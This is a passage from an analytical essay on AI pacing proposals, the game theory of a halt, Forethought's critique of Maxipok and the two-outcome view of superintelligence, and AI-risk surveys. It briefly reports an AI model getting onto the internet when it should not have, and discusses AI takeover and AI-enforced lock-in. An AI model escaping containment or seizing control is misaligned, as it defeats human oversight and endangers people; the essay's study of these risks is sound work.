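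| Proposal | What it limits | Who enforces it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and the computing power behind it | National governments first, then treaties | Until humanity deliberately chooses to go further |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | All work towards superintelligence, in every country | An international authority, with force if necessary | Until people can build it safely |
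| Amodei | How fast AI improves, especially with AI's help | Outside evaluators and new laws, then agreements between countries | Perhaps an extra year or two |
| Altman and Brockman | How far AI exceeds people | Nobody specified | Each limit lasts until companies show adequate safeguards |

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and investors. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September after one of them got onto the internet when it shouldn't have, and it says the pause had "a real competitive cost". Infobae puts four of the company's computing contracts at about $710 billion, or 14 times its annual revenue. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Brockman, three days after he and Altman published their proposal, told staff revenue was now the company's "north star".

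Companies can't easily solve this by agreeing to slow down together. Days after Amodei's first essay won support from his main rivals, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for agreeing to restrict improvements to their products. On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" but which nobody can enforce in court, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, since the company asking for a slowdown is also winning the race.

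Countries compete in the same way. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China so that America and its allies stay ahead while they slow down. That may reassure Americans, but it gives China less reason to agree, because China would be expected to lose the slower race. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* starts with an international agreement, but the group's later *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic rules.

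A halt also becomes harder to maintain as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that were among the most capable anywhere. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some capable models, and Anthropic now recommends a tenth of that. But any fixed threshold will eventually fail if algorithms keep improving. If a government capped training at a hundredth of what a superintelligence would need today, and better algorithms cut that requirement by two-thirds each year, the cap would stop working in a little over four years. The government would have to keep lowering the cap, which would increasingly restrict ordinary uses of AI, or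 restrict the research itself. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research as well as large data centers, although policing research is much harder and more intrusive than counting chips.

### Monitoring and the interest in survival

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies have enough of it to build the most advanced systems. Some of the best technical tools for checking what chips are doing don't exist yet, but inspectors who can walk into a data center can often do without them. A report from IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that America work with China to prepare verification methods. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the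 pace of AI research done by AIs.

Current promises are much harder to check. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training its next model, so nobody outside can confirm the six-week delay. The 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety. Evaluators working inside the company could examine both the delay and the exemptions, if they were free to publish their findings.

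Whether a halt can last also depends on how dangerous the parties think superintelligence is. Imagine two rival countries that each value winning the race at 1, the other winning at 0.2, and both holding back at 0.6. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both, and its probability is the same whether one country races or both do. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

| What the two countries do | Value to the first country if the chance of catastrophe is 10% | Value if it is 50% |
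|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The first races, the second holds back | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both race | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| The first holds back, the second races | 0.18 | 0.10 |

At 10%, racing is better for each country whatever the other does, so both race and end up slightly worse off than if both had held back. A treaty would need strong penalties. At 50%, neither country gains by breaking the treaty as long as the other keeps it, but if one expects the other to race, it will race too. With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it puts the chance that its rival is secretly racing below a third. Inspections can keep that suspicion low, so they help even when both sides sincerely want the halt.

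Aguirre relies on this shared interest when he compares limits on AI to agreements that control the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because everyone could see what a nuclear weapon did, whereas governments have to judge the danger of superintelligence before anyone has built it. Amodei believes developers can make AI safe, so he has less reason to accept a halt than Yudkowsky and Soares do. A frightening but survivable accident might bring people's estimates of the danger closer together.

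The benefits of weaker AI also affect whether countries keep to the agreement. Aguirre expects AI tools to transform medicine, science and education, and to help people govern AI itself. In the example above, a country gains by breaking the agreement only if the chance of catastrophe is below 40%. If good tools raised the value of holding back from 0.6 to 0.8, that threshold would fall to 20%, so countries that were less worried about catastrophe would also keep to the agreement. However, tools that speed up science could also speed up AI research, which would make cheating easier.

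### A pause or permanent abstention

Many supporters of a ban don't want it to be permanent. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 asks for a prohibition only until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support for doing so. Aguirre also accepts that humanity might eventually choose to build systems that are less like tools and more like wise benefactors. Soares thinks giving up superintelligence forever would make the future orders of magnitude worse, but he wants a ban because he expects the first attempt to fail. He and Yudkowsky suggest that people with enhanced intelligence might later solve alignment.

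These people see a halt as a way to reach the good outcome, so they can support it and still believe that superintelligence leads to one of two extremes. Permanent abstention is a different goal and much harder to achieve, because a small but steady yearly risk of collapse would eventually end any agreement, whereas a pause has to last only until researchers solve alignment.

A pause might also become permanent without anyone planning it. If ending it requires a scientific consensus that never forms, or if alignment proves impossible, people would have to keep renewing the pause or accept the danger. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Mowshowitz doubts that companies have a way to build it and keep humans in control. *Being Against Handoverism* argues that every alternative to putting AIs in charge is either worse or too unstable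 to last, except not building superintelligence at all.

How bad it would be never to build superintelligence depends on whether one considers people alive now or the long-run future. People alive now could still have long, comfortable lives with very good tools, although some would die because medicine advanced more slowly. Economists try to weigh these deaths in models of AI risk. In the long run, civilisation could give up most of what it might achieve, unless value grows much more slowly than the resources people use.

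## Do possible futures fall into two clusters of value?

When the two-outcome claim is about the long-run future rather than people alive now, much of it also depends on how value grows with resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, examines this version of the claim most precisely. Like Forethought's earlier *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, it argues against the all-or-nothing view.

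### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Bostrom (2003) argued that utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing should prioritise reducing existential risk above everything else. He calculated that cutting this risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than 10 million years. He later proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

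Maxipok makes most sense if all the futures that avoid catastrophe are about equally good. Otherwise, people might do more good by improving those futures than by making them more likely. Bostrom recognised this, remarking that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios are either very good or very bad, and less useful when they vary continuously.

Forethought turns this remark into a precise claim called Dichotomy, which is about how much difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Dichotomy holds if there is a good chance that this difference is at or near zero, a good chance that it is large and positive, and little chance that it falls in between. This must also remain true whatever people do, because a policy that could lead to a future in between would give people something to aim for besides avoiding catastrophe.

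Dichotomy is broader than the two-outcome claim, since it also covers futures without superintelligence. It is weaker in one respect, because futures in the upper cluster must have high value but needn't be close to the best possible. If every surviving civilisation achieved about 30% of the best possible value, there would be two clusters, and neither would be utopia.

### What an action can change

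Forethought compares existential risk reduction with other ways of improving the future by measuring each action *x* against a baseline *b*, in which people waste the time or money they control.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *P*ₓ | Probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take action *x* |
| *P*_b | The same probability under the baseline |
| *K*ₓ | Expected value of the future if people take action *x* and no catastrophe happens |
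| *K*_b | The same expected value under the baseline |

A catastrophe counts as zero, so the expected value of an action is *P* × *K*. Its gain over the baseline is

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first term is the action's existential impact, the impact it has by changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, the impact it has by changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. Maxipok is the claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-run future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%.

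Forethought's main counterexample is a world in which new bioweapons let small terrorist groups kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable from then on.

| | *P* | *K* | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
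| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world government makes the future worse in expectation, even though it is the right choice under Maxipok. With the other numbers unchanged, the world government would be better only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

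Both of these futures would belong to the upper cluster on most definitions, since one is worth 95% as much as the other. So the existence of two clusters doesn't justify Maxipok unless the upper cluster is also very narrow compared with the amount by which people can reduce the risk. Forethought grants its opponents that the upper cluster is this narrow, but disputes that futures fall into two clusters.

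The distribution of value across possible futures also determines what counts as a catastrophe. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, which is close to his own view. Eliminating the risk would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

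But the average could be 10% because every surviving future is worth about 10%, or because one in ten is close to the best and the rest are nearly worthless. In the second case, the nearly worthless futures would count as existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe would fall from 80% to 8% and the value of success would rise from 10% to 100%. The expected value is 8% either way, but with two clusters, almost all of the possible improvement comes from avoiding catastrophe, as Maxipok assumes.

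Some critics think Forethought holds Maxipok to too high a standard. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, points out that Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right. He would give it up only for practical guidance that works better. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, adds that Maxipok is easier to agree on. America, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent.

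### Would surviving societies converge on the best one?

Bostrom expected two clusters because he thought many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would eventually achieve 90%.

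An immortal dictator is an obvious counterexample. Such a ruler might learn what is morally best and not care. Even if moral knowledge would change their motives, a dictator who liked their present aims could refuse to hear the arguments. Competition between societies might push them all towards a single form, but Forethought expects future people to understand such pressures well enough to resist them together.

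A better argument for convergence is based on how people's spending changes as they get richer. Suppose a person's preferences have the form *U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is spending on themselves and *y* is spending on moral causes. Each extra unit of *x* matters less than the one before, while each extra unit of *y* matters about as much as the last. If *f*(*x*) = ln *x* and *g*(*y*) = 0.001*y*, an extra unit of spending on oneself is worth 1/*x*, which falls below 0.001 once *x* passes 1,000. This person therefore keeps the first 1,000 units and gives away the rest. With a fortune of 2,000 units, they give away half, and with a billion, they give away 99.9999%. A civilisation with access to billions of galaxies could therefore spend nearly all its resources on moral causes, even if its members had only weak moral concern.

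Forethought replies that some selfish desires can also never be fully satisfied. People may want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. One person who wants to be the richest alive can be satisfied, but a million people who want this will compete without limit. Moral concern can also be mistaken, and might lead people to fill the galaxies with temples to their god. As people get much richer, insatiable preferences matter more, whether or not they are good.

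One commenter argues that people who want to do whatever turns out to be right should come to hold similar views, because they can share their evidence. But if one person's goal is to help chickens and another's is to help cows, no new information would settle their disagreement. The argument therefore supports a cluster of good futures only if people who want to do whatever is right control most of the resources.

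People could reach the best future even if it is rare among all possible futures. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to flying machines, which are common because engineers designed them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one. An upper cluster could exist for the same reason, if somebody with enough power aims for it.

### If value has an upper limit

A near-best future would be much easier to reach if value had a low upper limit. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time are free and wonderfully happy, there is no war, and nature on Earth has recovered. Hardly anyone would trade a guarantee of that world for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. That preference suggests that this utopia already has a sizeable share of the best possible value,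 even though it needs only a tiny part of the universe.

One way to express this is *V* = *f*(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ), where *v*ᵢ is the wellbeing of individual *i* and *f* rises more and more slowly towards a limit. If the limit is low, most civilisations that survive will get close to it, and those that die out soon will be worth little.

If the ceiling on value were low, an AI takeover that left survivors free and happy would also fall in the upper cluster, so the middle would still be empty.

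The ceiling is hard to defend in a form that has these effects. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, it must count any aliens, and there may be vast numbers of them. Humanity could then make only a small difference to a huge total. Almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a small range, so doubling humanity's contribution would nearly double the value it adds, as if there were no ceiling. Such a view also implies that what people ought to do today depends on how well distant aliens and ancient societies fared.

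The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) find that this makes a great future easy to reach only if the ceiling applies to the total of good things minus bad things. If good and bad things have separate ceilings, a large civilisation reaches the ceiling for good things early, and after that only its bad things make a difference. Even a very small proportion of suffering is a large amount across a galaxy, so the civilisation would have to eliminate almost all of it for the future to be great.

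Suffering causes a further problem, because a limit on how bad things can get seems much less plausible than a limit on how good. Forethought imagines a future that uses the whole solar system to keep beings in excruciating pain, and suggests that one ten times as large would be about ten times as bad. Futures could then lie anywhere from slightly bad to unimaginably bad, and there would be no reason to expect them to cluster. Civilisation could reach about 10²² star systems, so the worst future might be more than 10²² times as bad as the common-sense utopia is good. Even a very small chance of that future would make human survival bad in expectation, which would imply the opposite of Maxipok.

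A commenter doubts that such futures are likely, because people who would rather die than go on living could end their lives. He makes an exception for suffering that someone creates to threaten altruists. But his argument assumes that sufferers are able to end their lives, and a digital mind owned by someone else might not be.

### If the best uses of resources far exceed all others

Suppose one use of matter and energy produces far more value than any other. Forethought calls this substance "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, for example, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per joule. Compared with the enormously good future of a civilisation that made valorium, the future of one that made anything else would have almost no value.

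Forethought tests the idea by asking whether likely uses of resources, excluding harmful ones and those close to the best, are on average less than a thousandth as good as the best use. The comparison must be limited to likely uses because people don't arrange matter at random.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived intensity of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same. These findings are compatible if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience but differs greatly between kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby,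 and either may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

Forethought also offers a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who thinks the best possible experience is more than 1,200 times as good as their own best moments should take the three days. Most people probably wouldn't, but human brains didn't evolve for happiness, and other minds might be capable of much more of it. An animal can lose far more in a few minutes than it can gain, which may be why terrible pain is so much easier to cause than great joy.

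Forethought is agnostic about whether valorium exists, which seems right because all the evidence comes from one species. If it does exist, futures of intermediate value are ruled out only if a civilisation devotes either all its resources to valorium or none.

### Value as a product of many factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "eutopia" has at least 90% of that future's value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least half.

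They think a rich and peaceful civilisation could lose most of its potential value through a single mistake without any of its members noticing. People might own digital minds as they now own software, or give them the vote and soon be outnumbered. People might fill the universe with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge also matter, or leave it nearly empty when more happy lives would have been better. On many moral views, serious flaws of this kind are common today. Environmentalists, religious conservatives and people who want open borders all think the present world falls far short of what it could be, for different reasons.

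These mistakes would be especially harmful if the value of the future were the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If five factors each reached 70% of their best, the future would have 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of its maximum value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that each of five factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average future then achieves about 3% of the maximum value, and only one in a thousand gets above 48%. Their model implies the following distribution.

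| Value, as a share of the maximum | Share of futures |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 51% |
| 1% to 10% | 40% |
| 10% to 50% | 8% |
| Above 50% | Less than 0.1% |

This distribution has one peak, close to zero. Multiplying the factors explains why a careless civilisation would lose most of the possible value, but it doesn't produce a second cluster near the top. A second cluster would form only if something raised all the factors together. If the five factors always had the same score, the average future would achieve 17% of the possible value, and 13% of futures would achieve more than half. A civilisation that was good at reasoning about ethics and acted on its conclusions might raise all five together.

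Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, objects that the model undermines the case for trying to improve such futures. If value depends on many factors, people who correct one mistake will still make most of the others. Correcting it might raise the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best possible to a billionth, whereas protecting a civilisation that would otherwise get everything right preserves nearly all the possible value. Shulman therefore thinks the worlds that matter most are those where better reasoning, bargaining and wealth would lead people to the best outcome unless a disaster, such as a permanent dictatorship, prevented it.

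One of the essay's authors replied that this depends on the number of factors. With five factors, each at 70%, perfecting one raises the future's value from 17% to 24% of the maximum. With a hundred, the same improvement raises it from about 3 to 5 parts in 10¹⁶ of the maximum. So if there are many factors, the worlds in which people's efforts matter come close to fitting Dichotomy, but if there are few, intermediate outcomes are worth working for.

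*Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth 1/100,000 as much as the best feasible one need not be barren or hollow, since today's world without any pain might be worth no more than that.

### The case that value is binary

Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, has defended the view that possible futures fall into two clusters, under the slogan "value is binary". He gives substantial probability both to futures with at least 99% of the optimal value and to futures with between −1% and 1% of it, and little to anything else. He assumes that value grows roughly in proportion to resources once civilisation has developed all the important technology.

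In his view, the great futures all come about when people build superintelligence, develop the rest of technology, work out what is right and then do it on the largest possible scale. Any civilisation that completes these steps should reach the same conclusions and have similar resources, so the results should be almost equally good. He expects the remaining futures to be nearly worthless because, as in the example of novelty, optimising hard for other things leaves almost nothing for what matters.

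Even an agent with mixed aims would usually go to one extreme. Suppose it uses a share *x* of the universe for good purposes and the remaining share *y* for something worthless, and wants to maximise *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y*. If *w* is 0.51, using everything for good purposes scores 0.51 and an even split scores 0.50, so it uses everything for good purposes. If *w* is 0.49, it uses everything for the worthless purpose instead, so the value of the future jumps from 0 to 1 as *w* rises past one half.

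This produces two clusters without relying on the fragility of value. The jump comes at the halfway point, rather than just below perfectly right aims as in Premise 5, so an AI that cared slightly more about the right things than the wrong ones would create a near-best future. But the result depends on adding the aims in fixed proportions, because an agent that maximised the smaller of *x* and *y* would divide the universe equally.

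Stein-Perlman accepts that a bargain between powerful agents could lead to that kind of split, but he thinks it unlikely because he expects a single power to win or all the powerful agents to come to want the same thing. A critic suggested an AI that used half the universe for one large-scale value and half for another, with a few planets for people whose wants are easily satisfied. Stein-Perlman agreed that this would be about half as good as the best outcome and said only that he didn't expect it. He also admits that he holds his view partly because he can't imagine other futures, which is weak evidence about civilisations so unlike any that have existed.

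Another commenter at first thought futures worth between 1% and 99% of the best possible future were perhaps ten times as likely as those worth more than 99%. The commenter then reversed this view, because good futures might differ in value by dozens of orders of magnitude, and 1% is only two orders of magnitude below the best. If values were spread evenly over 30 orders of magnitude, about one future in 15 would be worth more than 1%. Both the middle and the top would then be small, so a large upper cluster would still require someone to aim for the best future and succeed.

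### Dividing the universe

Forethought has a strong objection to the two-cluster view. Even if valorium exists, different groups could control different parts of space. If those who produce valorium hold a share *s* of all resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is about *s* times as valuable as the best possible future, as in the deal between the two AIs in *AI 2027*. Individuals can also split what they own between selfish and moral purposes.

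The division might last because star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. Attackers would have to cross light-years and hit precise targets, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Each group could then keep its first territory indefinitely, even beside much richer neighbours. If people with better values had slightly more influence when settlement began, the whole future would be slightly better, though no catastrophe would have been prevented.

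One commenter thinks Dichotomy would hold again if space were divided among enough groups. Suppose each of *n* groups gets an equal share and, independently of the others, has a 30% chance of using it in the best way and otherwise produces nothing. On average, the civilisation achieves 30% of the best possible value, with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/*n*). With ten groups, the standard deviation is 14 percentage points, so results vary widely. With 10,000, it is less than half a point, so nearly every civilisation that survives long enough to divide up space ends up very close to 30%.

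There would then be two clusters, at 0 and 30%, and Maxipok might be good advice. But the upper cluster would be a middle outcome, so the two-outcome claim would be false. The groups would also probably not be independent, because they would all descend from a few societies on Earth and share many of their values. The final share would then vary more, and early changes to those values could move the whole cluster.

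The disagreement with Stein-Perlman is therefore largely about how many agents hold power when space settlement begins. Two clusters are plausible if one agent with simple aims controls everything, but if several agents with different aims survive, many possible futures fall between them, whatever is true about valorium.

### Averaging over theories

Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how much better the best things are than the rest. Forethought argues that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Suppose that under one theory the future will be worth either 0 or 1, and under another every value between them is equally likely. Someone who finds the two theories equally plausible should put the chance of a value between 0.1 and 0.9 at 40% (half of 80%). Someone 90% confident in the first theory should put it at 8%.

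The paper acknowledges that this calculation is too simple, because it measures both theories on the same scale. If the best future is worth 1,000 on the two-peaked theory and only 1 on the other, all the second theory's middling futures are worth less than a thousandth of the best, so they fall into the lower cluster and the average has two peaks after all.

Philosophers have no agreed way to compare value across moral theories, and whether the best futures are better on one theory than on another depends on the method. One method assumes that the gap between the best outcome and nothing has the same value on every theory, which leaves the simple calculation unchanged. Another assumes that some ordinary event, such as a stubbed toe, has the same value on every theory. This makes the best futures much more valuable on theories with valorium, so it supports two clusters.

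Forethought answers that the second method leads to absurd results. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a theory on which the best use of resources is 10 times as good as ordinary uses, 9% to one on which it is 1,000 times as good, and 0.9% to one on which it is 100,000 times as good. These theories add 9, 90 and 900 to the expected value, so the least likely theory contributes the most. Even more extreme theories would contribute still more, and the total might grow without limit. This is a good reason to distrust the second method, but it doesn't show that the method supporting Forethought's conclusion is correct.

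The problem is less serious for a forecast. Someone who only wants to know how likely a middling future is can choose one moral view and ask what will happen to civilisation. They will still be uncertain about how many groups will hold power and what those groups will want, so they will assign some probability to middling outcomes without comparing moral theories.

### Lock-in and the middle

Premise 2 is that whatever holds power after AI overtakes humans settles the future permanently. Forethought largely agrees that this could happen, and considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. An AI that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare itself with the original to make sure its goals hadn't changed. Temporary power could also become permanent in stages. A dictator who was secure for ten years might use them to gain another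 twenty, and then get an advanced AI that could keep the regime in place forever.

Lock-in could make an outcome permanent without making it extremely good or bad. A dictator's aims could be cruel, kind or odd, and lock-in would preserve whatever society they led to. It could also preserve a mediocre constitution, or a division of space that gives a third of the territory to people with good values.

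Lock-in also conflicts with the idea that surviving societies gradually converge on the best one, because convergence requires mediocre societies to keep changing. Suppose a mediocre society has a 1% chance each year of starting on a path to a near-best future and a 1% chance of locking in its present values. Half of these societies will stay mediocre forever. If the yearly chance of lock-in is only 0.1%, about one in eleven will. Anyone who believes in both lock-in and convergence therefore has to explain why AI would make the best and worst states permanent but leave mediocre ones free to improve.

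Cotton-Barratt finds strict Dichotomy implausible, but he suspects that most kinds of lock-in that lead away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible. They would then count as existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be a priority under Maxipok. He accepts exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't. His claim would hold if value depended on many factors and lock-in fixed several of them badly, but not if lock-in mainly made a division of territory permanent. Neither he nor Forethought has estimated how common each kind of lock-in would be.

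Some people doubt that anything short of extinction has lasting effects, since past empires and ideologies have all changed or disappeared. Forethought points out that even this view would justify only a narrower goal than Maxipok: maximising the chance that a civilisation descended from humanity survives. If AIs killed everyone and built a civilisation of their own, that goal would still be met, so work on AI alignment would lose its priority.

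Lock-in by AI may also be less secure than it looks. One commenter notes that an AI with fixed goals would keep learning, and that new evidence might change how it understood the concepts that define its goals. It might also sometimes have reason to act at random, which would occasionally give it a chance to change course. Over very long periods, even small chances would probably be enough to end its rule. But its successors might not be able to recover what it had wasted, because they couldn't get back the energy it had used or reach galaxies that had since moved out of range.

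## What probabilities do researchers and forecasters give?

Someone who accepts the two-outcome claim should give nearly all their probability to very good and very bad outcomes of superintelligence. Surveys and published forecasts can help show how many people accept the claim. Most respondents don't seem to, although the surveys rarely include exactly the right question.

### The 2023 survey of AI authors

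In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the most useful survey for this purpose, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They invited more than 18,000 people who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered a $50 reward and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI risk wouldn't be especially likely to take part. Only 15%, or 2,778 people, responded. Their answers are now three years old and show what researchers thought in the year GPT-4 came out.

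Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, summarizes the results for the 2,704 people who answered in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

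| Long-run impact on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing much more | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 9% | 5% |

On average, the three middle categories get 68% (29 + 21 + 18) and the two extremes share 32%. The medians follow a similar pattern, although they total only 75%, since medians need not add up to 100%. The mean probability peaks at "on balance good" and decreases toward both extremes.

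Many respondents took both extremes seriously. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good ones. This overlap does not show support for the two-outcome claim, though it is sometimes read that way. Someone who gives 10% to each extreme and 80% to outcomes in between is part of the overlap and rejects the claim.

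The question was also about machines that outdo human workers, which need not be superintelligent. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Some of the 68% may therefore belong to futures in which superintelligence comes very late or never, which the two-outcome claim doesn't cover.

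### What had changed by 2026

Respondents to an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), gave about a one in three chance that the development would be "bad" or "extremely bad", compared with 27% in 2023. Grace repeated the larger survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon", so the closest comparison from 2026 is a much smaller survey.

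The online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be very or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative. The table below groups the 2023 categories in the same way.

| | Good | Neither | Bad |
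|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, average probability | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| October 2026, share of respondents | 48.5% | 22.4% | 29.1% |

The two rows are very similar, but they measure different things. Each person in the 2026 survey chose a single answer. Someone who thought utopia 60% likely and extinction 40% likely would probably have ticked "very good", and the survey would not have recorded the other 40%. So it can't show whether anyone considers both extremes more likely than the outcomes between them. The numbers are also tiny, with only ten people choosing "extremely negative".

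Views on timing have probably moved more. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of researchers thought artificial general intelligence already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence, a more demanding standard, only a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. They also seem to have underestimated the pace of some progress. They thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that within three years people were using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades. People who expect slow progress have more reason to expect a middling outcome, so the 2023 respondents may have given that outcome too high a probability, though this doesn't mean they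 were wrong about whether the results would be good.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that partly solves this problem by asking about slow and rapid progress separately. Between May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers from AI experts.

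| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid scenario, which is much closer to what the two-outcome claim is about, raises the risk fivefold, to 10%. The other 90% could be utopia or something far more ordinary. The 10% also includes catastrophes short of extinction, such as one that killed a tenth of humanity.

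The same experts also forecast less extreme harms. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Assuming rapid AI progress, they gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. These events fall between extinction and utopia, but they may not be final outcomes, because a country could go through a disaster or a dictatorship on its way to either extreme.

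An earlier round of the panel came closer to asking how AI will turn out overall. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". That would be an enormous change but well short of extinction or utopia, though 2040 may be too early to judge the final result.

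### It depends whom you ask

Estimates of the risk of disaster vary greatly with how survey respondents were selected. The 2023 survey asked some AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. In February 2026, the organisers of a private summit on existential risk asked attendees nearly the same question, limited to the period before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% and a mean of 34% among the 59 whose answers were public. The audience at a Harvard event gave a still higher median, between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

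People who choose to work on a danger, or to spend an evening hearing about it, are likely to think it is serious. One commenter on the survey of safety leaders guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. By contrast, Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes from a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that most are not very worried. None of these groups is a neutral sample of people who have thought hard about superintelligence, and it is hard to see how anyone could find one.

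### Individual estimates

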